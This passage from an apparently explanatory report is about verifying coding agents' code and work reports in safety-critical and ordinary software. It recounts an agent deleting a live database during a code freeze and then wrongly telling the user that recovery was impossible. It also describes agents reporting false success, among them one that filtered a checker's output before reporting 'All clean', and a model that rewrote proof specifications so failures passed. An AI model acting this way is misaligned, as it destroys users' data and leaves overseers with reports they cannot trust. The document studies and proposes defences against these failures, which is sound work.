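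Structural coverage didn't reveal the problem, because tests written after the faulty code still covered 95% to 99% of its lines on average, depending on the model. The tests often triggered the fault too, which suggests that their expected answers were wrong, although the researchers didn't check those answers directly. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their own tests didn't eliminate the gap. Once a model had seen the code, the task description made almost no difference to how many faults its tests found.

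The detection rates are low partly because the faults were chosen to be hard, and several of the models were small and cheap. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative than either rate. It supports DO-178C's rule that tests come from requirements, and it suggests a simple improvement: having the agent write tests in a separate session that doesn't contain the code. This removes only one shared cause of error, because the same model still writes both the code and the tests. Even in the new conversation, its tests missed three quarters of the faults.

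### Estimating the effect of shared causes

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how often two pieces of backup equipment fail together. The same model can describe two checks on a piece of software, such as a test suite and a written review. Let *q* be the probability that each check misses a fault, and let β be the share of those misses that have a common cause, such as a misread requirement. Then:

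probability that both miss = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The first term covers common causes, which defeat both checks at once. The second covers the cases where each check fails for its own reasons and the two failures happen to coincide. These examples are illustrative, not measurements:

| Each check misses (*q*) | Common share (β) | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.5% | 1% |
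| 10% | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.30% | 0.01% |

With *q* at 10% and β at 0.3, the second check cuts missed faults from 10% to 3.5%. But anyone who assumed the checks were independent would expect 1% and underestimate the risk by a factor of 3.5. This error grows as the checks improve. When each check misses only 1% of faults, the true rate of missed faults is about 30 times the rate for independent checks.

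Adding more checks of the same kind soon stops helping. If the common cause defeats all of them, ten checks would still miss 3% of faults in the first example, because the term β*q* stays the same. To miss fewer, a project has to make the checks less alike or remove the shared cause, for instance by clarifying R12.

### Programs written separately

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. This approach depends on the versions failing independently.

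Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. In a million further tests, six programs never failed and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time.

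However, two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests. The published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. For example, some programmers had forgotten that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

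Knight and Leveson warn that their result might not extend to other programs, and they don't conclude that N-version programming is useless. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get those parts wrong in the same way. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

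In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. In a million more tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different languages didn't prevent these shared failures. Many of the programs had the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

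Majority voting still helped. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million tests, while groups of three averaged 131. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which two better ones can outvote. Most of the failures that remained after voting seem to come from a single shared fault. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs each, and the highest number of failures for any group of three was 419. If all 18 had failed on the same 419 inputs, about 31% of the groups would contain at least two of these programs, and the average would be 131 failures, as observed.

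The agents in this experiment worked from the same specification but never saw each other's code. When one agent writes both the code and its description, the two share much more than a specification, so their errors are probably more closely related, although this experiment didn't measure that.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that two versions of a program fail independently at the reliability aircraft need. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of flight.

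### Different models, similar mistakes

Using a second company's model as the reviewer should reduce shared errors, but probably by less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

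Models from the same company agreed slightly more, and accurate models agreed more even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, better models will miss fewer faults, but a larger share of the faults each one misses will be faults that other models miss too.

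Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would probably also agree on them more than a third of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier work typically found for human forecasters. Both kinds of task are very different from reviewing a pump's software, so these figures can't supply a value for β, but they do make zero implausible.

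Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. A model reviewing code could likewise approve a misreading of R12 because it reads R12 the same way.

### What human reviewers rely on

A human reviewer could provide the missing independence, but only by looking at something other than the agent's account. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

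The developers rarely watched agents work, and many reviewed the results using substitutes for reading the code. Several judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the summary. One checked that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". Another had the agent draw a diagram of the code in a large pull request, then used the diagram to check whether the parts fitted together. If the agent had misunderstood the code, the diagram could contain the same misunderstanding.

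One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Such agreement justifies some confidence, but less than agreement between unrelated experts would, because there is evidence that models make some of the same mistakes.

Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues depended on them to know exactly how the code worked. The participants gave agents fairly small tasks, which made light supervision less risky, but agents have since taken on longer ones. Interviews with 17 people can show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

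*Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced agent users, in which 13 worried about subtle bugs passing review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones. Developers then have to take in a lot of work at once, which makes it more tempting to rely on the agent's summary.

It is also hard to tell afterwards whether someone reviewed the code properly. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers' screen recordings, cautions that scrolling and open windows don't prove attention. A signature on a review form doesn't prove it either.

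### The Replit deletion

An incident in July 2025 shows what can happen when the agent that caused a problem is also the source of information about it. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

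According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduced, the agent then told him that restoring the database was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback function anyway, and it worked. Fortune instead describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts the agent was wrong. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which lists database changes as covered by a rollback.

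The agent may have invented its answer or not known about the function. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. The separation and the planning mode limit the agent's access, so they don't depend on its understanding or honesty.

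The experiment used a business application, not a certified safety system, and a certified project should never give an agent that kind of access. Such a project could still depend on one source for information about its code. An engineer investigating a pump failure might ask the agent that wrote the software which versions contain the fault, and a wrong answer could leave dangerous pumps in use.

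### What regulators ask for

Aviation rules focus on evidence rather than on who or what wrote the code. The European aviation regulator, EASA, describes DO-178C in its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* as a set of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. Code from an agent has to meet the same objectives as code from a person.

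What counts as independence is less clear when the author is an agent. DO-178C calls for someone other than the developer to verify an item, but it also allows a tool to do equivalent verification. A company could open a second session of the same model and call it the reviewer. Even if an assessor accepted that, the two sessions could make most of the same mistakes.

DO-178C's rules on tools offer some protection. A tool needs qualification, a formal demonstration that it is reliable enough, if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. An agent that drafts code for engineers to verify in full would not need qualification, but an agent whose reviews or trace tables count as finished evidence would. For the two strictest qualification levels, EUROCAE, the European body that co-publishes these standards, explains that a tool's developers should not write certain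 tests of it. By the same reasoning, an AI company's own benchmark results would not be enough to qualify its agent.

Regulators are also working on AI that is part of a product or service. In a 2026 paper, EASA warns that the behaviour of AI systems can be hard to describe fully in requirements and that people may trust their output too much or too little. The proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper on AI covers systems that operate without a person present. For medical devices, RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026 US and UK regulators discussed rules better suited to products with generative AI.

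If an agent writes the code for a drug pump, the pump itself may contain no AI. Rules for AI products might then not apply, even though a model wrote both the pump's software and its safety evidence. The manufacturer would still have to satisfy IEC 62304, which requires traceability but does less than DO-178C to ensure that someone other than the author checks the traceability links.

Agents can also write safety cases (or assurance cases), which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Each claim, such as "the pump stops before a dangerous amount of air reaches the patient", rests on evidence such as test results. The FAA's comparison notes that DO-178C recognises such arguments as a way to justify an alternative method, and that evaluating them generally requires technical specialists.

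If the agent that wrote the pump's software also writes its safety case, the argument may be logically valid and still rest on the misreading of R12. A fluent argument could make the fault harder to see. It may be safer to have a person write the argument and ask a model to look for flaws in it, because the person can check each objection the model raises.

### How agents could improve the evidence

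Agents could also improve safety evidence. Maintaining trace tables is slow and dull, and people make mistakes in it too. An agent can compare every requirement with every test after each change, while a human reviewer may have time only for a sample. It could find that R12 has no test with several small bubbles, or that a design document names a function that isn't in the code.

Agents are better suited to finding problems than to certifying that there are none, because a reported problem is easier to check. If an agent reports a missing test, an engineer can look for it, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. The report is therefore useful even if the agent isn't independent or especially reliable. If the agent reports that nothing is missing, the engineer would have to repeat the whole search to check.

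Engineers have long used duplicate programs to detect faults. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much. Sweden's railways used a pair of programs that turned the signals red when their results differed. Neither system would have detected a fault that both of its programs shared.

Agents could also review code against a specification. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers tend to share the errors of the model that wrote the code, and that a specification gives them something outside the code to check it against. It cites a study in which developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when human-written specifications guided the review. Developers can adopt bad suggestions, so this is only indirect evidence that the reviews found more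 real faults.

Whether an agent makes the final product safer depends on what happens to the other checks. Suppose a careful engineer and an agent each miss 10% of faults, for unrelated reasons. If both review the code, only 1% of faults get past them. If the engineer signs off whatever the agent approves, 10% get through, so the agent has saved time without improving safety. An agent checking its own code could do much worse. The models' own tests missed 86% of the hard faults that Konstantinou and colleagues selected. If an agent's review missed the same share and the engineer relied on its approval, 86% of faults would get through.

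The order of work therefore matters. An engineer who reads the requirement and the code before the agent's report forms a largely independent judgment and can still benefit from the report.

### Evidence from open-source projects

Most measurements of false work reports and outdated documents come from ordinary open-source software, and the rates may be different in certified projects. Some differences should make misreports rarer or easier to catch, since certified projects have detailed requirements, a named reviewer for many items, and a process for assessing what each change affects. An engineer who replaced the pump's air sensor would have to consider which documents and tests need updating, which many open-source projects don't require.

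Safety-critical software also differs from other software in ways that could make misreporting worse. The code is usually private and often written for unusual hardware, so a model has seen less code like it in training and may guess more. The standards also require many more documents, which gives an agent more opportunities to make false statements. A busy team that must document every change may let an agent fill in the forms and then only skim them.

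The finding that separately written versions of a program share mistakes is more likely to apply here. It has held for both people and agents writing a missile-defence program from a specification that originally came from an aerospace company. But those programs were small, between 327 and 1,004 lines in the 1986 experiment, and Knight and Leveson point out that many faults in large systems occur where components meet.

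## Checking an agent's claims against the code and the record

A check can catch a false statement only if it compares the statement with the right evidence. Ordinary programs can compare many statements with the code using very little computation. Claims about past work have to be checked against the session log, and checking that the software does what its owner wanted usually takes a second reader or an independent test.

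### Names, tests and examples

A path lookup searches the repository for every file path that a document mentions. A match is usually reliable. Ghimire and Damian reviewed 100 paths their program had found, and 99 were correct, even though the program accepted a partial path such as `auth/links.py` for `src/auth/links.py`. When the program reported a path as missing, it was wrong more often than not. A symbol lookup works the same way for functions and classes. Neither lookup shows whether a file or function does what the document describes. Package names also need the registry and approval checks covered earlier.

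Compilers and type checkers catch many invented names in code, but they don't check whether comments or work reports are true.

The simplest way to check a claim that "all tests pass" is to rerun the full test suite at the commit the report describes, on a machine the agent doesn't control. Many projects already do this through continuous integration, a service that builds and tests every proposed change. A passing run doesn't show whether the tests cover the behaviour that matters, which is a bigger worry when the agent wrote the tests.

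Examples in documentation can work as tests too. Python's `doctest` tool runs the examples in a document and compares the results with the ones printed there. If the web shop's README has an example in which a new login link expires after 15 minutes, but the code allows 60, the example fails. The sentence "each link works only once" stays unchecked until someone writes an example for it. Some commands, such as those that deploy the shop or delete data, are unsafe to run automatically.

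Some evidence suggests that running the instructions in documentation finds errors that reading them doesn't. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) compared three agent-based tools on recent commits from six popular projects. A general-purpose coding agent found 34 errors that the other two tools missed. Of these, 22 were invalid usage instructions, often ones the agent could try out.

### Turning a sentence into an import rule

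The web shop's context file contains the sentence "Code in `src/auth/` must not import from `src/db/`." In the structured form that Ghimire and Damian used for such rules, it becomes:

- applies to: `src/auth/`
- exceptions: none
- forbidden: `src/db/`

A program then works out which folder each import statement in `src/auth/` points to and reports any that lead to `src/db/`. This tests the sentence as written. The owner's purpose was presumably to keep database access out of the login code, which is not quite the same:

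| Line in a file in `src/auth/` | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `from src.db.users import find_user` | Found | It imports directly from the forbidden folder |
| `import_module("src.db.users")` | Missed | Python loads the module while the program runs, and the checker reads only import statements |
| `from src.services.accounts import find_user` | Missed | `accounts.py` may simply pass on the function from `src/db/` |
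| `sqlite3.connect("shop.db")` | Missed | It opens the database without using `src/db/` at all |
| `from src.db.users import User`, in a block that only type checkers read | Possible false alarm | It has no effect when the program runs, so the owner may not mind it |

Translating a sentence into structured form can also go wrong. In 15 of the rules that Ghimire and Damian's program flagged as broken, the structured form didn't match the sentence or left out an exception. A structured rule is only a few lines long, so a person can review it once and then let the program run after every commit.

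A checker may also pass a rule because it had nothing to test. If it looks for violations in `src/auth/` and someone renames that directory to `src/login/`, it finds no files and therefore no violations. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark that turns 823 project rules into programs, avoids this by marking a rule as inapplicable rather than followed if the agent's work never triggered it.

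These checks can run while the agent is still working. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns instruction files into programs that check imports, coding style and commands. If a project forbids `npm run compile` and the agent tries to run it, the tool blocks the command and shows the agent the rule. Some rules are hard to check this way because they require judgment. For example, one rule in Microsoft's VS Code editor forbids a component from using another component's storage keys, and applying it requires judging which component a key belongs to. Sharma leaves such rules to a language model, which can warn the agent but not block it.

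Sharma tested the tool on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, using instruction files that a model had written from the projects' documentation. With the tool, 88.3% of the final changes broke none of the rules it checked, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the written instructions. That comparison is partly circular, because the same programs gave the agent feedback and then scored its work. Human reviewers checked a sample of the violations that these programs reported in existing code and judged 82.8% to be real.

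The share of tasks solved also rose, from 53.0% to 57.3%. This result is more convincing because the benchmark's own tests measured it, but the whole net gain came from two of the 12 projects.

### Comparing a diagram with the code

An import rule covers one boundary, while a reflexion model covers a whole diagram of the architecture. A developer draws a box for each part of the system and an arrow for each dependency, then lists the folders that belong to each box. A program extracts the actual dependencies from the code and compares the two. For the web shop, the result might be:

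| Dependency | In the diagram | In the code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login → services | Yes | Yes | The diagram is right |
| Login → database | No | Yes | The six old imports are undocumented |
| Checkout → payments | Yes | No | Nobody built the planned payments folder |

A search for forbidden imports would not have found the missing payments folder. But a reflexion model covers only dependencies, so it can't check the order of login steps or how long a link lasts. A mistake in the list of folders also makes the comparison wrong.

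Developers don't always fix the mismatches a check finds. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later, and the architects often changed the diagram instead of the code. Changing the diagram still helps readers who rely on it. They also cite a project where the check ran in continuous integration and the team fixed violations before each release, so reporting a mismatch while the change is still under review may help.

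### Comparing a report with the log

None of these checks can show whether an agent did what it reported. For that, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare a work report with the session's trajectory. Its inputs are the complete report and the trajectory up to the moment the agent delivered it. Later messages are left out, because a user's complaint would give the answer away. It works in three steps:

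1. It picks out the claims in the report that the trajectory could confirm or contradict.
2. It compares each claim with the recorded commands and outputs. Instructions based on the false reports that Yang and colleagues had already studied direct it to common problems, such as a result from the wrong version or a check that covered only part of the work.
3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and its reasons.

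The baseline was the same model with the same report and trajectory, but its only instruction was a request to find any unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on claims that people had already labelled. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that a method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The last three rows of the table convert these rates into counts for 1,000 claims, assuming that 200 are unfaithful:

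| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims caught | about 174 | about 119 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | about 26 | about 81 |
| False alarms | about 17 | about 32 |

The assumed 200 in 1,000 is close to the share of unfaithful claims in the test. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims were unfaithful and the detector made errors at the same rates, it would catch about 43 and raise about 21 false alarms, so roughly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

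One report described a list as having "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. The code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector flagged the claim and the baseline did not.

A strict standard can cause false alarms, like FaithDetector's about the installation command in the first section. FaithDetector flagged the claim that `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json` only because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, although npm normally creates it. Listing the folder would settle that question in a second, but a false alarm about a deployment could take much longer to resolve. The same strictness helps with reports such as "All clean", where the missing observation matters.

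The results look much better than those of the judges in Advani's tests. Some of those judges had a checklist with the rule that an agent that only read data could not have completed a task that required changing it. Even so, GPT-4o could distinguish false successes from real ones only about 54% of the time. An ordinary program could apply that rule without error by checking whether the agent sent a request that changes data.

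FaithDetector uses a newer model, which probably explains part of the difference, but its question was also easier. It only had to determine whether the trajectory supported a claim, while Advani's judges had to determine whether a task had succeeded. The human annotators labeled claims using the same records as the detector, so both could wrongly accept a false claim that the records appeared to support.

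The test also doesn't show that the instructions about common problems caused the improvement, since FaithDetector had a fixed answer format as well and the baseline did not.

If this detector graded agents in training and still caught 87% of false claims of complete work, an honest report of partial work would need only a little over 13% of the full reward to score higher on average than a false claim. But Yang and colleagues measured the 87% on ordinary reports, not on reports from agents trained against the detector. Such training could lower the detection rate by teaching an agent to make the kinds of false claim the detector misses, or to run a superficial command whose output seems to support its claim.

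A grader that only penalises false claims also rewards an agent for leaving things out. Yang and colleagues suggest testing graders with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that is too cautious. All three should get the same score for the work and different scores for the report. For the seven tooltips, the accurate report would list the six finished ones and mention that the chart button still lacks one. Withdrawing the whole claim would avoid the false statement but hide the six finished tooltips.

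### Reports that carry their evidence

Checking would be easier if agents included evidence in their reports. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming success should state which revision it means, which conditions it tested, which record supports the claim and what remains unchecked.

The "All clean" report had none of this. Besides running the error checker, Biome, with its output filtered, the agent had completed a build and a check of the translated text. A better report would be:

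| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Revision | Commit `4f2a91c` |
| Conditions | A build, a translation check, and Biome on 236 files with its output filtered to lines containing "Checked" |
| Output | The build and the translation check succeeded. Biome printed "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." |
| Not checked | Whether Biome found any errors, because the filter would have hidden them. It needs another run without the filter |

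The commit identifier is invented, but the other details come from the case. The last row clearly shows that the result is unknown. An agent that had to fill in that row might have run Biome again, which would have been better than admitting that the result was unknown.

The agent can still fill in a form like this wrongly. The harness already has the commit, the exact command and the full output, so it could add those parts and leave only the interpretation to the agent. It should also keep the unfiltered output.

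When a claim turns out to be wrong, it also has to be corrected everywhere it appears. The agent that miscounted its to-do files had to correct the total in a status file as well as in the conversation.

It is not known whether such reports help people make better decisions. Yang and colleagues present them as proposals that still need testing, and a busy developer may skim a detailed report just as quickly as a short one. It makes sense to require the evidence mainly for claims that people rely on when deciding whether to merge or deploy something.

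### Agents that maintain documentation

Documentation needs repeated checks because the code keeps changing. Baek and colleagues' tool, READU, runs after each commit. A filter first discards commits that are unlikely to affect the documentation. One agent then checks the documentation against the repository, and another checks it against outside facts such as web links and package versions. Another model removes weak alerts from these checks, and an agent drafts corrections for the rest.

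READU raised 325 alerts on 6,000 commits. Of these, 244 identified real errors that the commits had introduced, and 217 of READU's drafted corrections were right. One Linux commit had renamed `mmap` to `mmap_prepare` in the code but not in a guide, and the maintainers accepted READU's fix. A simpler checker that only matches names found no real errors in the same commits.

READU cost less than a cent per commit on average. Baek and colleagues reported 66 errors to the projects, whose maintainers confirmed 44 and had fixed 26 when the study appeared. The researchers didn't measure how many errors READU missed, and its precision varied. In the React project, only 3 of its 14 alerts were correct, partly because it treated simplified examples as incomplete documentation.

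In *DocSync*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) built a system that updates a function's description when its code changes. A program extracts the function's name and parameters, and a search finds related documentation. A language model then drafts a new description, and a critic compares the draft with the code. If the critic rejects the draft, the model revises it, up to a set number of times.

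A judge model gave DocSync's descriptions an average of 3.44 out of 5 and an older code model's 1.91. The critic raised DocSync's average only from 3.25 to 3.44, which is well within the margin of error for a test with 32 examples.

The test was also too easy. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy created each "outdated" description by cutting the correct one down to its first sentence, so the model had to expand a true description rather than correct a false one. DocSync scored 97% on one measure, whether the first sentence matched the original, but the model could get that right by copying its input. The results are weak evidence that DocSync can repair real drift.

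*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system that used customers' questions to find problems in documentation. It ran for 43 days on the support queue of a large service for A/B testing, which compares versions of a product on different groups of users. One agent answered each ticket using only the documentation, and another compared that answer with the engineer's. If the engineer's answer included something the documentation lacked, the system recorded a gap, drafted the missing text and sent it to a person for review.

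In one ticket, a customer's analysis job had disappeared. The agent found plausible explanations in the documentation, but none of them was the cause. Maintenance had restarted the machine in the middle of the job, and the restarted job was subject to a time limit that no document mentioned. The documentation contained no false sentence about this, so comparing it with the code would not have flagged one.

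The system processed 499 tickets and found 92 gaps. Masoero scored 192 of the agent's answers, which contained 1,121 factual claims. The engineers' replies addressed only 302 of these, and a panel of judge models rated 245 of the 302 (81.1%) as correct. The accuracy of the other claims, nearly three quarters of the total, is unknown.

As a test of the repairs, the agent answered 35 of the tickets again with the updated documentation. The judges, who didn't know which answer was newer, preferred the newer one in 71.4% of cases (95% confidence interval 55% to 84%). This suggests the repairs helped with the questions that had exposed the gaps, but new questions would be a harder test.

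More than 90% of the gaps were missing information, so there is much less evidence of how well the system handles outdated statements. A component that looked for documents affected by code changes found nothing in the 43 days, though it could only examine code that someone had linked to one of 21 documents. Drafting a fix took less than five minutes, but Masoero didn't measure how long people spent reviewing the drafts, so the system may not save any work overall.

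Asking coding agents to report any inconsistencies they find takes much less effort. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* tested an instruction that gave existing code priority over documentation and asked for a list of conflicts. With this instruction, both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, although Codex CLI had rarely mentioned them without it. The share of runs that passed their tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

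In those projects, the document was always the outdated side. In a project that is moving away from an old library, the existing code is outdated, and agents following the same instruction would keep copying it. The list of conflicts would still be useful there.

### Review by a second model

A second model can look for errors that no fixed program covers, but its verdict on a whole piece of work may be unreliable. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

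Asking for specific errors seems more useful. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that had written the material reviewed it twice, each time in a new session, and found 42.7% of the errors across both reviews. One of these reviews combined with one by another company's model found 56.7%.

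The second model may simply have been a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. A small, cheap outside model was no better than the original. The data are also in some doubt, because the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

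A reviewing model can also make things worse. In Sharma's experiment, a model that criticised each change against the instruction file lowered the share of changes without violations from 67.0% to 50.3%. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes reviewers that edited the code themselves. One fixed a program only by removing formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading it. Another broke a program by tidying up the code for a delicate special case. Having the reviewer list suspected problems without editing the code is safer, because a person or a test can then check each one.

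"The reviewer found no problems" is itself a claim about past work. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a review should count only if the system can show that the reviewer received all the material and returned a usable answer. In Song's data, fourteen of the outside models' reviews had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output, and the original scoring had counted them as reviews that found nothing.

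### Tests the agent did not write

The evidence for independent tests is better. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents series of 20 requests taken from the histories of real Python projects. After each request, hidden tests based on the developers' own tests checked the work. The agents didn't see the results, and each request started from the code the previous one had left.

On average, only 51% of the series ended with all the hidden tests passing, partly because each series had 20 chances to go wrong. After an unnoticed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, and agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the failing tests. The agents submitted their work after passing their own tests, but those tests hardly reduced the chance of a mistake.

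Cuadron and Gupta then gave the agent one chance to repair its work after each failed request, telling it only that verification had failed. With these repairs, the share of series completed rose from 51% to 59%, but the share in which a working test broke along the way also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

A new feature has no independent tests yet, so someone has to write them. The web shop's owner could write a few from the original request before reading the agent's code.

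### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only particular cases. The developer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of the proof that the program meets it. If an agent falsely claims that the proof is complete, running the checker exposes the error immediately. But the checker can't verify that the specification matches what people wanted.

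The drug pump's requirement R12 limits the total air that passes in 15 minutes. The agent that misread it might write this specification:

volume of any single bubble > 1 ml ⇒ the pump stops

The correct one is:

A(t) > 1 ml ⇒ the pump has stopped by time t

where A(t) is the total air in the 15 minutes before t. The agent's code meets the first specification, so a proof of it would be perfectly valid, even though the pump would still ignore a stream of small bubbles.

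An extra assumption can hide the same fault. If the theorem assumes that at most one bubble passes in any 15 minutes, the total is the size of that bubble, so the faulty code also meets the correct specification. The proof then doesn't cover the dangerous case, in which more than one bubble passes within 15 minutes.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in early runs of a Lean benchmark, Moonshot AI's Kimi model often edited parts of the file that it was not allowed to change. It sometimes rewrote the specification or added an assumption to the theorem, and some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. The test software now restores the original text.

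A proof is still valuable because it reduces what a person has to read. An engineer can compare the specification and its assumptions with R12 instead of reading the whole program.

### Matching the check to the misreport

Most of the figures in this section measure how many errors a check finds and how often its alarms are right. A check that does well on both may still do little to reduce harm if people ignore its alarms or review less carefully because they rely on it. The failure messages in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Sharma's rule checks and the instruction to follow existing code all improved the resulting software in controlled tests. None of these studies followed teams long enough to show that a check reduced faults in the software people use.

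| Kind of misreport | Best check | What it misses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong file path or function name | Lookup in the repository or library | False descriptions of things that exist | Good for paths, though many alarms are false; effect in use unmeasured |
| Outdated example or command | Running it automatically | The surrounding prose, and commands that are unsafe to run | Limited: one comparison suggests that it finds errors other methods miss |
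| False statement about dependencies | Import checker or reflexion model | Indirect access and modules loaded while the program runs | Moderate for detection: Ghimire and Damian found missed violations in 5 of 40 rules that had passed |
| "All tests pass" | Running the full suite again at the same commit | Behaviour that the tests don't cover | Strong for this claim, because the new run checks it directly |
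| Overstated or misattributed work | Comparing each claim with the trajectory | About 13% of unfaithful claims in one test, and anything the trajectory doesn't show | Good for detection in one study; effect on decisions untested |
| "The feature works" | Tests by someone who hasn't seen the code | Cases that the tester didn't think of | Moderate: outside failure messages improved the final code in a controlled test |
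| Outdated guide or design document | Documentation agent with human review | An unknown share of errors | Moderate for READU's alerts, weak for DocSync; long-term effect unmeasured |
| Misread requirement | A person compares the requirement with the tests or specification | Misreadings that the person shares | Mostly reasoning; a second model found some extra errors in one small study |
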